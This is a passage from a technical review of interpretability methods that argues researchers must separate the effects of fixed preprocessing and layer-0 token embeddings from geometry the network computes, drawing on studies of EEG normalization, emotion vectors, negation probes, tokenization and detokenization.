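Research on canonicalization supports this view. Canonicalization converts each input to a standard form before prediction, for instance by turning every photograph upright. *Adaptive Canonicalization with Application to Invariant Anisotropic Geometric Networks* (2025) contrasts this with data augmentation, in which developers train a network on altered copies of each example to encourage it to treat them alike. Augmentation does not guarantee that the network will do so. *Understanding Learning Invariance in Deep Linear Networks* (2025) found that nonlinear networks need more data to learn an invariance this way, and that learning it is harder for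 models with more parameters. It also cites earlier work in which the learned invariance deteriorated on unfamiliar data, although its own tests suggested that learned invariance is fairly robust. A developer who wants a system to ignore amplitude therefore has good reason to build that invariance into the front end.

The objection is right about the system. If the fixed steps remove amplitude, the system really is insensitive to it, and usually more dependably than training could have made it. But this insensitivity is not evidence of learning. *Inverting Data Transformations via Diffusion Sampling* (2026) notes that a suitable canonicalization step makes the whole system respond consistently to a transformation "for any predictor", which includes a predictor with random weights.

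The distinction has practical consequences because people reuse trained weights with different preprocessing. *A Negative-Control Protocol for Clinical EEG Foundation-Model Benchmarks* (Zare, 2026) evaluated five pretrained models for electroencephalography (EEG), which records electrical activity in the brain. The preprocessing differed between datasets and did not reproduce every model's original setup. All the pipelines cut the recordings into four-second pieces (epochs) but treated amplitude very differently.

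| Dataset and task | Values that share a mean and standard deviation | Differences in overall amplitude that reach the model |
|---|---|---|
| CHB-MIT, seizure detection | one channel in one epoch | none |
| TUAB, abnormal recordings | one channel in one recording | between epochs of a recording |
| Sleep-EDF, sleep or wake | one channel across one person's epochs | between epochs of a person |
| CAUEEG, dementia | no z-scoring | between epochs, recordings and people |

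One of the five models, REVE, was tested on all four datasets with the same pretrained weights. On CHB-MIT, preprocessing removes changes in an epoch's amplitude, apart from small effects of clipping, so the complete system ignores them regardless of what REVE does. On CAUEEG, Zare's preprocessing does not remove such changes, so whether the system ignores them depends on REVE. The claim "REVE ignores amplitude" would therefore be about the preprocessing on CHB-MIT and about the model on CAUEEG.

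Showing that a model *learned* something requires separating the parts that training changed from those it could not change. This is true even if "the model" is defined to include the normalization, which is a valid definition. A paper can report that its system is invariant to amplitude without the controls above, but it needs them if it attributes that invariance to pretraining or to the network's representations.

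### Whether designers remove only what doesn't matter

Another defence of the original inference is that designers normalize amplitude away because it is irrelevant. On this view, a well-trained network would have ignored amplitude anyway, so crediting the network with learning to ignore it does little harm.

Designers often have good reasons to remove a factor before the input reaches the network. *A Comparative Study on How Data Normalization Affects Zero-Shot Generalization* (Ahmed, Krompaß and colleagues, 2025) tested four forecasting models on datasets they had not been trained on. RevIN, which removes each series' level and spread and restores them in the forecast, reduced the error by 89% compared with raw input. Series from different domains can differ enormously in scale, and the models handled this badly without normalization. This result weakens the defence that the networks would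 have learned to handle scale anyway, because removing it would not then have helped so much.

Amplitude can be a nuisance in heart recordings because it varies with the equipment, but some diagnoses depend on it. Salimi, Kalmady and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring Best Practices for ECG Pre-Processing in Machine Learning*, trained three kinds of classifier on three datasets, with and without min-max normalization, and repeated each training run 20 times. Normalization was slightly harmful overall. After correction for multiple tests, it made a statistically significant difference for seven of the twenty conditions.

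Normalization had the strongest effects on recognizing high voltage in the left ventricle (the heart's main pumping chamber) and thickening of its walls. All three classifiers recognized both conditions better without it. This is expected for high voltage, since that label describes the signal's amplitude. Normalization made no detectable difference for an unusually slow heartbeat, which depends on timing.

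Researchers also disagree about amplitude when they study the same aspect of the heart. *A Vision Transformer for ECG-Based Detection of Left Ventricular Systolic Dysfunction* (2026) trains a model to detect weak pumping, and z-scores each lead (one of the recording's channels) to deal with differences in amplitude between patients. *A Multimodal and Explainable Machine Learning Approach to Diagnosing Multi-Class Ejection Fraction* (2026) predicts how much of its blood the ventricle pumps out with each beat, and many of its model's most influential ECG features are summaries of voltage or amplitude. A feature's influence in one fitted model doesn't prove that the prediction needs it, since other features may carry the same information. Still, this evidence makes it hard to call amplitude irrelevant to pumping strength.

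In *ECG Latent Feature Extraction with Autoencoders for Downstream Prediction Tasks* (2025), a third group divided every recording by the largest absolute amplitude in the whole dataset. They avoided z-scoring because it would have reduced differences between patients that they consider clinically important.

If amplitude were irrelevant to a task, that would justify removing it, but the removal would reflect the designers' knowledge rather than anything the network learned. The missing geometry also isn't evidence that amplitude is irrelevant, because the network could not have used it.

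### How much rests on one preprint

Wei and Wu's paper is a short preprint, and as of October 2026 it appears to have no published reply or independent replication. Some parts of their case depend more on replication than others.

Identical inputs produce identical activations as a matter of algebra. More data could not overturn this claim, although a mistake about a particular model's code could make it inapplicable to that model. The finding that the encoder added nothing to transfer is empirical and much less secure. The Raman encoder is small, and the six datasets average about 550 spectra each. A larger encoder, or one trained on more varied pipelines, might well transfer better than its normalization alone. The HuBERT-ECG result somewhat eases the concern about size, because even the smallest version of that model has about 30 million parameters, but the same two researchers ran both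 tests.

The paper's abstract describes the problem as widespread, but the audit of released models can't support that claim. Estimating how common the problem is would require counting how many papers in a representative sample draw the mistaken conclusion, because a developer can normalize every input without claiming that the network learned anything from it.

Zare's EEG study tests whether pretrained models help with diagnosis, not whether they are invariant to preprocessing, so it isn't a replication. But it gives separate evidence that untrained controls can change a conclusion. Zare scored models by AUROC, on which 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. On seizure detection, REVE scored 0.793 with its pretrained weights and 0.691 with random ones, so pretraining seems to have helped. On the dementia task, it scored 0.570 with pretrained weights and 0.667 with random ones. Because the order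 reversed, each task needs its own untrained control.

The seizure result also shows how normalization can limit a comparison between a network and simpler methods. REVE scored 5.4 points higher (interval −0.4 to 11.2) than the best set of handcrafted features, which scored 0.739. Seizures can produce unusually large signals, so a simple measure of amplitude might also have scored well. But Zare z-scored every epoch before storing it and could not reconstruct the amplitudes to test this.

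## Whether geometry found in later layers was already in the token embeddings

Researchers can also make the opposite mistake of crediting a network's computation for a clear arrangement of activations in a deep layer when much the same arrangement was already present at layer 0. A language model looks up each layer 0 vector from a single token, so the structure of these vectors can't come from combining words.

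Structure at layer 0 can easily reach later layers. In most current language models, each block adds its output to its input instead of replacing it. If $e$ is the embedding at one position and $b_1, b_2, \dots$ are the outputs of the blocks there, the vector after block $\ell$ is

$$h_\ell = e + b_1 + b_2 + \dots + b_\ell$$

The embedding remains a term in this sum at every layer, although later blocks can outweigh or cancel it.

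### An emotion map in Gemma 2

Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) reported that emotion vectors in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 have an arrangement familiar from human psychology. The vectors vary most along two directions, which correspond to valence (how pleasant an emotion is) and arousal (how activated it makes a person). Hollowell (2026), in *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model*, repeated the analysis on Google's Gemma 2 27B and added a baseline that measures how much of the arrangement exists before the first block.

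Hollowell had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 205,200 short stories, 12 for each combination of 171 emotions and 100 topics. The analysis averages each story's activations from the 50th token onwards, by which point the emotion should be clear. For each emotion, it then averages over that emotion's stories and subtracts the average for all 171 emotions. Finally, it removes the main directions along which activations vary in 500 neutral dialogues, since those directions are unlikely to concern emotion. This produces one vector for each emotion at each layer.

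The baseline applies the same procedure to the same stories, but uses each token's embedding instead of its activation, so the network never runs. The table compares the results with those at layer 31 of 46, which Hollowell chose in advance to match the depth used in the original study. The human ratings are from 1977 and cover 45 of the emotions.

| Measure | Embeddings | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
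| Correlation of first component with human valence ratings | 0.479 | 0.720 |
| Correlation of second component with human arousal ratings | 0.179 | 0.668 |
| Variance along the first and second components | 23.1%, 14.5% | 26.7%, 13.4% |
| Cosine similarity of "afraid" and "scared" | 0.960 | 0.987 |
| Cosine similarity of "joyful" and "happy" | 0.916 | 0.977 |

In representational similarity analysis (RSA), the token embeddings match layer 31 with a score of 0.882, where 1 is perfect agreement. After the first twelve blocks, the score averages 0.887, so these blocks barely bring the geometry closer to its later form. The score stays near 0.90 for the next ten blocks and then rises to about 0.98.

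Hollowell uses "L0" for the output of the first block and reports the embeddings separately. Without the embedding baseline, a reader could have attributed most of the emotion map to the first block.

The blocks could still matter despite the score of 0.882, which, treated as a correlation, leaves about 22% of the variation in pairwise similarities unexplained. RSA also ignores the vectors' absolute directions, so the blocks could rotate all the vectors together without changing the score. Hollowell found signs of such a change by using the emotion vectors to score all 256,000 tokens in Gemma's vocabulary. An emotion's own word typically ranked around 23,700th at layer 22 and around 5,400th at layer 23. The blocks therefore seem to put emotions into a form that the output can use, although Hollowell did not check whether other kinds of words become readable at the same depth.

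### Why arousal is the informative case

Arousal is the only property in Hollowell's comparison that is largely absent from the embeddings but strong at layer 31. The correlation with valence is 0.72 after the first 32 blocks, but the averaged embeddings already reach 0.48. For arousal they reach only 0.18, so the blocks account for more of the arousal result. Hollowell also cites earlier work by Hollis and Westbury, who found that valence, but not arousal, appears among the leading components of static word embeddings.

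Correlations over 45 emotions are imprecise. The usual approximation gives a 95% interval of −0.12 to 0.45 for arousal in the embeddings, just below Hollowell's interval of 0.48 to 0.80 at layer 31. For valence, the corresponding intervals of 0.22 to 0.68 and 0.54 to 0.85 overlap. The comparison is rough because both sets of correlations use the same 45 emotions.

The 0.179 figure also refers only to the second principal component. Arousal could be present in the embeddings along another direction, and in layers 0 to 26 it matches the first or third component better than the second. At layer 26, the second component alone correlates with arousal at 0.41, while the second and third together reach 0.71. Hollowell gives no combined figure for the embeddings. The gap in arousal also narrows, to 0.28 against 0.62, without the step that removes neutral directions.

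The evidence therefore supports the claim that the blocks make arousal a main direction of variation, but not that they create it from nothing.

The arousal result is also Hollowell's least stable. The median correlation fell to 0.43 with random sets of 27 emotions instead of all 171, and Hollowell does not count the result as replicated. So the best evidence for computation by the blocks depends on the choice of emotions and layer.

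The study's only author checked a sample of 300 stories alone. Claude wrote all the stories, so the results concern emotion as Claude depicts it in fiction. Gemma 2 27B is a base model, never trained to act as an assistant. The baseline applies only to Gemma. Anthropic does not publish Claude's weights, so outsiders can't check how much of the original finding was already in Claude's embeddings.

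### Sentiment with and without "not"

A researcher can design a task so that a linear probe cannot read the answer from the token embeddings. *A probe at layer 0 is a lie detector for your experiment* (Leung, 2026) demonstrates this with two tasks on Gemma 3 1B, a much smaller model with 26 blocks. It is a personal blog post whose prompts insert adjectives into fixed templates, so it is more useful as an example of the method than as evidence of how the model handles ordinary writing.

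In the first task, Leung trained linear probes to distinguish positive adjectives from negative ones, using 144 prompts for training and 48 with different adjectives for testing. Accuracy was already 100% at layer 0 and stayed there through most of the network, dipping to about 96–98% in the deepest layers. A paper that reported only the accuracy at layer 10 could easily present it as evidence that the model computes sentiment.

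The second task added negation. "Wonderful" and "not terrible" counted as positive, while "terrible" and "not wonderful" counted as negative. The label is an exclusive-or of the adjective's sentiment and the presence of "not", so neither one alone predicts it.

A linear probe can't solve this task from averaged embeddings. Suppose it gives "wonderful" a score of $p$ and "terrible" a score of $q$, and adding "not" changes the score by $n$. Without "not", the probe needs

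$$p > q$$

With "not", it needs the reverse order:

$$q + n > p + n$$

The $n$ cancels, leaving $q > p$, which contradicts the first requirement. Adding a word also makes the prompt longer, but this shrinks every other word's share of the average by the same factor, so it cannot reverse their order.

As expected, accuracy at layer 0 was exactly 50%. Over the next seven layers it was 59%, 64%, 56%, 73%, 88%, 97% and 98%, and it reached 100% at layer 8. There were only 64 test prompts, so the dip from 64% to 56% is a difference of about five prompts and is probably noise.

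Leung also trained probes on randomly shuffled labels, to check that the probes weren't succeeding just because they were flexible. In the first task, the real probe beat this control by as much as 73 percentage points. Since the real probe scored about 100%, the control must have scored about 27%, far below the 50% expected by chance. This suggests that scores can vary widely in such a small experiment, although the rise from 50% to 100% is too large and steady to dismiss as noise.

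The averaged embeddings already contain both the adjective and the "not", and a nonlinear probe could combine them. The rise shows that the blocks combine the two in a way that a linear probe can use. Leung doesn't claim that layer 8 computes negation, because a probe can't identify which components compute it.

### Learned, but not computed in context

Leung concludes that plain sentiment was "linearly present in the input". That is true of the input to the first block, but not of the token IDs, which are only labels. If the embedding table still had its random starting values, a probe trained on one set of adjectives should do no better than chance on another. The probe's 100% accuracy on new adjectives is therefore evidence that training gave adjectives with similar sentiment similar vectors.

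Geometry inherited from the embedding table is learned, and the blocks helped to shape it, because training adjusts the table using gradients backpropagated through them. But the model does not compute this geometry from context. "Wonderful" has the same vector at layer 0 in "wonderful" and "not wonderful", so its similarity to "glorious" at that layer cannot depend on the surrounding words.

Hollowell's baseline is harder to interpret because it averages whole stories. Random vectors with thousands of entries are almost perpendicular. If two texts each contain four different words and share two of them, their average vectors under a random embedding table would have a cosine similarity of about 2/4, or 0.5, whatever the words meant. Stories about being afraid and being scared probably share many words, such as those for a racing heart, so even a random table would place the two emotions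 close together. This would happen even if the stories never named the emotions, and none of the 300 stories that Hollowell checked contained its own emotion word.

The score of 0.882 therefore reflects both Claude's wording and Gemma's learned vectors. Repeating the baseline with a random embedding table would help separate the two, but Hollowell does not report such a test. The table below lists what the test could distinguish.

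| Why two inputs are close | Layer 0, random table | Layer 0, trained table |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed steps give them the same tokens | close | close |
| They share many words | close | close |
| Training gave their words similar vectors | not close | close |
| The blocks combine their words in context | not close | not close |

The blocks could also have discarded the original arrangement and built a similar one, so similar geometry at layer 0 and layer 31 doesn't prove that they carried it forward. To find out, a researcher would have to change the embeddings and see whether the later geometry changes with them. Conditional probing has the more modest goal of measuring what a later layer adds to layer 0.

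### Shared wording in later layers

Word overlap continues to affect the similarity between texts' representations long after the embedding layer. Rizwan, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models*, tested this with groups of three texts: an anchor, a paraphrase of it, and a distractor with similar wording but a different meaning. The anchor might be "The dog chased the cat", the paraphrase "A feline fled from a hound" and the distractor "The cat chased the dog". The anchor and distractor contain the same words, so averaging the token embeddings in each text gives the same vector for both.

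At each layer, a model passes the test if the anchor $a$ and paraphrase $p$ are closer to each other than either is to the distractor $d$:

$$\text{dist}(a,p) < \min\{\text{dist}(a,d),\ \text{dist}(p,d)\}$$

Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3 failed on many examples at every depth, although they did better in later layers. Training the models to follow instructions improved results mainly in the second half of the network. Rizwan and colleagues also tested two models trained specifically to judge similarity of meaning. These were almost perfect when the distractor named a different person or thing, but struggled when only an attribute or relation changed, as in the dog and cat example.

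A linear probe's failure to identify the input tokens from a later layer's activations is poor evidence that the geometry has come to reflect meaning. Rizwan and colleagues trained linear probes to identify the input token at each position. The probes were very accurate in the earliest layers and least accurate around the middle of the network, but errors caused by word overlap were also most common around the middle.

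These results don't show that the similarity in the middle layers comes directly from the embeddings, because the blocks may create new similarities by processing similarly worded texts in similar ways. Either way, a researcher who finds that two groups of texts cluster separately at a late layer needs to check whether the groups also use different words.

The effect also affects tools built on these models. BERTScore rates summaries using a language model's activations. In Rizwan and colleagues' test, it rated a distractor with overlapping wording at least as highly as the correct summary in 64% of cases. They also used the AlphaEdit technique to change individual facts in a model. This changed the model's top answer for 56.6% of unrelated prompts with similar wording and 49.3% of those with different wording. The gap is modest, and the high rate in both groups suggests that most of the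 disruption had causes other than similar wording.

### Cities whose numbers begin with zero

Comparing a later layer with layer 0 at the same position can miss an effect of how the input is written. Park (2026), in *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks*, trained small transformers on geometry questions about 5,075 cities, such as the distance between two of them. Each city was identified only by a random four-digit identifier, which the tokenizer split into single characters. The models never received coordinates, so they had to infer the map from the answers.

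Cities whose identifiers began with zero formed separate clusters in the activations. Park suspects this is because numerical answers never start with zero. A distance appears as 769, not 0769, so a leading zero indicates that the digits are an identifier rather than a quantity. Park did not test this explanation and left these cities out of the analysis.

Park read the activations at the identifier's last digit and the punctuation mark after it, usually after the fifth block. At layer 0, cities 0865 and 1865 have the same vector at each of these positions. Attention must have brought in the leading zero from an earlier position, so the clusters at these positions are not inherited from layer 0. But they reflect how the identifiers are written rather than where the cities are, so structure that the blocks compute in context is not necessarily about the subject of the study.

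Leaving out these cities was reasonable here. The identifiers are random, so the exclusion removes about a tenth of the cities without favouring any region. Real identifiers are often not random. US postal codes that start with zero, for example, are mostly in the Northeast, so the same effect could produce a cluster of northeastern towns that looks like knowledge of geography. To detect this, a researcher would have to examine layer 0 at every position in the postal code, or run the test with randomly reassigned codes.

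### Leaving layer 0 out of the analysis

Some researchers exclude layer 0 because they regard it as a record of the input rather than part of the model's reasoning. Zeng and Wang (2026) do this in *Abstract representational geometry supports inference in large language models*, which studies how language models infer a hidden rule. The model receives one of four invented words, such as "baf", and must answer "left" or "right". From time to time, all the correct answers reverse without warning. A model that has learned that the answers reverse together can switch its answers for all four words after one mistake.

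Zeng and Wang measured how well linear classifiers could identify which of the two rules applied. Across pairs of words, accuracy was 86.2% in sessions where the model made this kind of inference and 78.8% in sessions where it didn't. The difference was clearest in the higher layers. Zeng and Wang excluded layer 0 because it "primarily reflects static token input encodings" rather than states formed during the task. They also excluded the final layer, whose activations are closely tied to the choice of the next word.

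Their reasoning is sound for the hidden rule. They read the activations just after the invented word, where the layer 0 vector is the same under both rules. The correct answer can't be read from that vector either, because each word requires "left" under one rule and "right" under the other. Leung's second task has the same exclusive-or structure. Many of the analyses also join the activations from several layers into one long vector, and adding layer 0 would only give the classifiers another copy of the word's identity.

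Excluding layer 0 matters more for the study's claim about the words themselves. Zeng and Wang report that lower layers encode which word the model has just processed, with accuracy above 99% across the network, while the hidden rule becomes clearer in higher layers. They present this as a division of labour between lower and higher layers. But different tokens have different embeddings, so much or all of the information about the word was probably available before the first block. Without a measurement at layer 0, the study may attribute to the lower layers information that was already in the embeddings.

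Layer 0 would also provide a check on the experiment, because accuracy for the hidden rule should be at chance there. A higher score would reveal an error, such as one word appearing more often under one rule than the other. Zeng and Wang could have left layer 0 out of the combined vectors and still reported it separately, using all the tokens of each invented word.

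## Factors that a text tokenizer hides and the network recovers or erases

Text front ends lose information mostly in the cleaning before tokenization, not in the splitting. Google released cased and uncased versions of BERT, and the uncased version's cleaning step converts text to lowercase and removes accents. The release notes, *Smaller BERT Models* (2020), recommend the uncased version for most tasks, unless capitals matter, as they may in recognizing names.

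GPT-2's byte-pair encoding starts from the bytes in which a computer stores the text and preserves all of the text. The documentation for *tiktoken*, OpenAI's tokenizer software, describes this method as "reversible and lossless".

Lossless tokenization can still hide a factor from the network. In OpenAI's example, the tokenizer often splits "encoding" into "encod" and "ing". The network receives two integers, neither of which shows that the first token has five letters or starts with "e". The vocabulary file contains each token's spelling, but the network never receives that file. It can only learn about spelling indirectly, from how tokens are used in text.

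Language models learn some of the spelling information that a tokenizer hides. The blog post *Linear encoding of character-level information in GPT-J token embeddings* describes how Kaushal and Mahowald (2022) trained 26 nonlinear probes to tell from a token's embedding which letters the token contains. MW and JB, who wrote the post, found that linear probes can also recover such information, and their interventions suggest that GPT-J uses it in spelling tasks. Spelling can therefore be readable at layer 0 even though the token numbers don't express it.

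A lossless tokenizer can also turn a small change in the text into a large change in the network's input. *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs* (Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from Llama 2, which splits "Hawaii" into two tokens and "hawaii" into four, so lowercasing one letter doubles the number of vectors that enter the first block for that word.

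### "Polish" and "polish" in an uncased model

Uncased BERT gives "Polish" and "polish" the same token. The two words are also in the same position in "She read some Polish poetry" and "She bought some polish yesterday", so their vectors at layer 0 are identical.

From the first block onwards, attention adds information from neighbouring words such as "poetry" and "bought" to the vectors for "polish". In later layers, these vectors can therefore form two clusters, one for the nationality and one for the furniture product. If a researcher colours the points by the word's original capitalization, the colours will match the clusters almost perfectly, and a probe trained to predict the capitalization may be nearly always right. This doesn't violate the data processing inequality, because the surrounding words carry information about the capitalization into the network.

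Suppose a tokenizer lowercases all text, and a researcher trains a probe on the network's activations to predict whether the original word was "Polish" or "polish". She has 100 sentences about the nationality and 100 about polishing, and the probe gets all 200 right. She then picks 20 of the nationality sentences at random and changes "Polish" to "polish". The tokens stay the same, so the activations do too. The probe still predicts a capital in those 20 sentences, and its accuracy drops to 90%.

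She can conclude that the model separates the two uses of the word and that the use predicts the capital in her original sentences, but not that capitalization reached the network or that the network represents it. Hugging Face's *BERT base model (cased)* says that the cased version of BERT distinguishes "english" from "English", so in that version the same clusters could come from the spelling, the context or both.

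#### Names in hospital notes

Paik and von der Wense (2025), in *The Effectiveness of Uncased Tokenization for Clinical Notes*, compared the cased and uncased versions of BERT on hospital notes. Two of their datasets involve finding personal details such as names, which English normally marks with capitals. The uncased model scored higher than the cased model on one (93.3 against 92.2) and lower on the other (90.8 against 94.0). After long further training on hospital notes, the uncased model was slightly ahead on both. The words and their context therefore seem to supply most of the information lost with the capitals, at least in hospital notes, where capitals are often unreliable.

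Paik and von der Wense also converted the evaluation text to capitals. The cased models lost between 9.8 and 38.1 points. The uncased models lost nothing, which would be true for any weights because their input is lowercased.

A third version keeps the uncased tokenizer but adds a vector to each token's embedding to mark it as lowercase, uppercase, capitalized or mixed. It lost at most 2.5 points on the capitalized text. Capitalization does reach this network, so its robustness depends on the weights. But training may not have taught it to discount capitals. The model started from uncased BERT, which had already learned to do without them, and it may have learned little about the new vectors.

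### Counting characters in a line

Some tasks depend on character counts, which the tokenizer leaves implicit. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) studies how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts line breaks in text wrapped to a fixed width. In the paper's example, the Gettysburg Address is wrapped at 40 characters, and the first line is "Four score and seven years ago our", which is 34 characters long. Adding a space and the next word, "fathers", would bring the line to 42 characters, so it has to break. To predict this, a model needs the current count, the length of the next word and the line width, which it has to infer from earlier lines.

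Gurnee and colleagues wrapped ordinary prose at widths from 15 to 150 characters. At every width, Haiku predicted the line breaks with high probability by the third line.

#### What the embeddings carry and what the network adds

The token embeddings encode the length of each token. When Gurnee and colleagues averaged the embeddings of all tokens with the same number of characters, the averages for lengths 1 to 14 formed a roughly circular curve in the first two principal components, with a ripple in the third. Training must have produced this curve, since token IDs don't encode length.

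A token's embedding gives only weak hints about its position in the line (a twelve-letter token must end at least twelve characters in). "Our" has the same embedding at character 34 as at character 3, so the network has to accumulate the character count from several tokens.

Most of this happens in the first block, which Gurnee and colleagues call Layer 0. Each block has several attention heads, which gather information from earlier positions in different ways. Five heads in the first block together predicted the count with an $R^2$ of 0.93, and eleven heads across the first two blocks reached 0.97.

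Each of these heads attends to the last line break for the first few tokens of a line, then spreads its attention over recent tokens. The amount of attention on the line break therefore indicates roughly how many tokens have passed. The head's output corresponds to this count multiplied by the typical token length of about four characters, plus a correction, based on the lengths in the embeddings, if recent tokens were unusually long or short. Different heads move their attention away from the line break at different points, so their sum gives a finer estimate of the number of characters since the line break than any one head.

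#### The shape of the count

For each count from 1 to 150, Gurnee and colleagues averaged the activations at a point soon after these blocks. The averages form a single twisting curve with an intrinsic dimension of 1, and six principal components captured 95% of the variation among them.

A linear probe predicted the count with an $R^2$ of 0.985, but Gurnee and colleagues warn against concluding that the counts lie along a straight line. Keeping 150 counts distinguishable on a straight line would require some very long vectors. A curve that twists through six dimensions can separate neighbouring counts while keeping all the vectors similar in length.

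The token-length curve at layer 0 also ripples, but the count curve doesn't come from it, because a token with a fixed place on the length curve can fall at different places on the count curve depending on its position in the line.

#### Interventions on the count

To test whether Haiku uses the curve, Gurnee and colleagues set the activations to zero along the curve's main directions and, for comparison, along random directions. Removing the curve's directions greatly increased the model's prediction error when the next token was a line break, but had little effect otherwise.

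They also changed the model's count directly. In a prompt that was 42 characters into its line, they subtracted the average activation for the true count and added the average for a different one. Doing this at the last two tokens in three early layers changed whether the model predicted a line break, even when they confined the edit to the six dimensions of the curve.

A third test changed the text instead of the activations. Some counting heads also attend to the characters "@@", which mark positions in lists of code changes. Inserting "@@" into ordinary prose drew attention away from the previous line break and disrupted the prediction. Gurnee and colleagues tried 180 two-character strings, and most had only a moderate effect. The few that seriously disrupted the prediction were mostly related to code.

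The first two tests are strong evidence that the model uses the curve, and the third supports the explanation of how the heads build it. Outsiders can't repeat these experiments on Haiku without its weights, but Gurnee and colleagues have shared analyses of a line-break prompt in two open models, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen 3 4B.

### Joining the pieces of a word

When a tokenizer splits a word into several tokens, no single vector at layer 0 represents the whole word. Early layers combine the pieces, a process called detokenization.

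Kamoda, Heinzerling and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models*, looked for this process in GPT-2's weights without running the model on any text. The vector entering GPT-2's first block at position $i$ is $e_i + p_i$, the sum of a token vector and a position vector. A normalization step then divides it by its spread $\sigma_i$. After simplification, the score that determines how strongly a head attends from position $i$ to an earlier position $j$ is

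$$s_{ij} = \frac{(e_i+p_i)\,W\,(e_j+p_j)^\top}{\sigma_i\sigma_j} + \frac{b\,(e_j+p_j)^\top}{\sigma_j}$$

where $W$ and $b$ come from that head's trained weights. Multiplying this out gives six terms. The most useful one for detokenization is $e_i W e_j^\top/(\sigma_i\sigma_j)$, which compares the two tokens.

Kamoda and colleagues set the current token to "iens" and computed this term for all 50,257 tokens in the vocabulary. In head 7, the two highest scores went to "sap" (with a leading space) and "Al", which complete "sapiens" and "Aliens". Over the whole vocabulary, they measured how well each head's scores pick out pairs of tokens that often occur together in web text. Head 7 had an AUROC of 0.88, while head 1, which gives high scores to pairs of identical tokens, had 0.40. The terms that depend only on position are higher for nearby tokens, which also helps join adjacent pieces.

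This analysis identifies which pieces attention tends to bring together. It can't show whether the network then forms a representation of the word.

#### Swapping activations between words

Busigin and Pinter (2026), in *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, tested this in Llama 2 7B with words that the tokenizer normally keeps whole. They split each word artificially, for example "poor" into "po" and "or", and ran the model on both versions. Near the end of the network, they measured the cosine similarity between the vector for the last piece and the vector for the whole word. A high similarity means the model has more or less rebuilt the word.

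The measure also correlates with the model's predictions. The model's top next-token prediction for a split word matched its prediction for the whole word 78% of the time in the fifth of split words with the highest similarity, compared with 24% in the lowest fifth.

To find where the rebuilding happens, Busigin and Pinter paired successful splits with failed ones. "Poor" (similarity 0.91) and "error" (0.48) share the last piece "or", so they have the same vector in that position at layer 0. "Folder" (0.94) and "food" (0.51) share the first piece "fo". Each block has an attention component and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes each position separately. Using a technique called activation patching, the researchers copied one component's output at the last piece from the successful run into the failed run and measured how far the result moved towards the successful word.

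| Piece the two words share | Example | Gap closed by attention output | Gap closed by MLP output |
|---|---|---|---|
| last | poor, error | 53% in the second block | at most 28%, in the third block |
| first | folder, food | 1% in the second block | 53% in the second block |

No single component rebuilds the word. Attention matters most when the first pieces differ, because it carries information from the first piece to the last. The MLP matters most when the last pieces differ, because it combines that information with the last piece. The starting similarity was about 0.43 and the target about 0.95, so closing 53% of the gap raises the similarity to roughly 0.71.

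Attention always carries some information between neighbouring words, so Busigin and Pinter ran a control with pairs such as "the cat" and "a cat". Copying the same attention output closed 6% of the gap for these pairs, versus 51% for split words on a comparable measure.

The split and whole versions of a word end up with similar vectors even though their tokens differ, so the similarity must come from the network's weights rather than the fixed steps.

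#### Stored words or a gradual computation

Researchers differ on how the MLP contributes. *From Tokens to Words* (2024) argues that the network retrieves word representations from its MLP layers, as if from an internal dictionary, before they appear at the last piece. Busigin and Pinter scaled the second block's MLP output from zero to its normal size and found that the similarity rose smoothly from 0.78 to 0.95. They take this smooth rise as evidence against a discrete lookup.

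This test seems weaker than they suggest, because they scaled the MLP's output. Even if the MLP had looked up a stored vector, adding a growing fraction of that vector would probably still have moved the result smoothly. Gradually changing the MLP's input would be a better test.

Attention and the MLP divided the work in the same way in all twelve models that Busigin and Pinter studied, but at different depths. Models that encode relative position by rotating vectors inside attention took one to five layers to close 80% of the gap, while models with a learned vector for each absolute position took five to ten. GPT-2 uses learned absolute positions, so its first layer, which Kamoda and colleagues analysed, may contain only the start of the process.

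Busigin and Pinter could study only words with a single-token version to compare against. This excludes most rare words and names, for which detokenization probably matters most. *From Tokens to Words* offers some evidence for such words. It found that a model given the internal vector from a word's last piece, as if it were an ordinary input, could treat it as the whole word, even when the word was outside the vocabulary.

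### Token identities that fade inside the network

Detokenization may also make the original pieces harder to read. In 2024, Feucht and colleagues reported evidence of this in Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B. Llama 2 splits "northeastern" into "n", "ort", "he" and "astern". At layer 0, the vector for "astern" identifies that token exactly but contains no information about the three pieces before it.

Feucht and colleagues trained linear probes to use the vector at one position to predict the current token, the next token, or one of the three previous tokens. They trained a separate probe for each offset at each layer, including the embedding, on 428,000 tokens of varied text. They then tested the Llama 2 probes on 5,063 prompts about known subjects, such as places, and on 80,606 multi-token words from Wikipedia.

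At the last token of a name or multi-token word, the probes' accuracy for both the current and previous tokens fell sharply in the early layers. It didn't fall this way at other tokens, including earlier tokens of the same names. On their project page, Feucht and colleagues place the loss at around layer 10. They call it erasure. They had expected the last token to store information about the tokens before it.

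Uncased BERT's tokenizer lowercases "Polish" before the word reaches the network, so no vector at any layer or position depends on the original capital. Erasure, by contrast, happens inside the network. In Llama 2, the current token's identity is fully present at layer 0 and becomes hard to read only after the blocks have processed it.

The information may still be present. The vectors for "n", "ort" and "he" are still available at their own positions, and a nonlinear probe might recover more from the vector for "astern". The probes were trained on all kinds of tokens, so they could fail at the ends of words because the network stores the same information there in a different form. Feucht and colleagues found no sign that imbalances in the training data caused the drop, but probes trained only on the last tokens of words would be a more direct test.

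Busigin and Pinter's results may explain the fading. If the vector for a word's last piece comes to resemble the vector for the whole word as a single token, the original pieces should become harder to identify, since the single token was never split. The timing fits only loosely, because most of the rebuilding in two-piece words happens by the third block, well before layer 10. The two studies also used different kinds of words.

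Feucht and colleagues tried to use erasure to list the words and phrases that each model treats as units. They scored each token sequence by how much the probes' confidence in its pieces fell between layers 1 and 9. In 500 Wikipedia articles, this method recovered about 1,800 sequences from Llama 2 and about 900 from Llama 3. Multi-token words or named entities made up 44.9% of the Llama 2 sequences but only 5% of the Llama 3 sequences. Some of the other sequences were plausible units, such as "gold medalists", but the method also missed nearly all of the multi-token words in the articles. A drop in probe accuracy is therefore an unreliable sign that a model has assembled a word.

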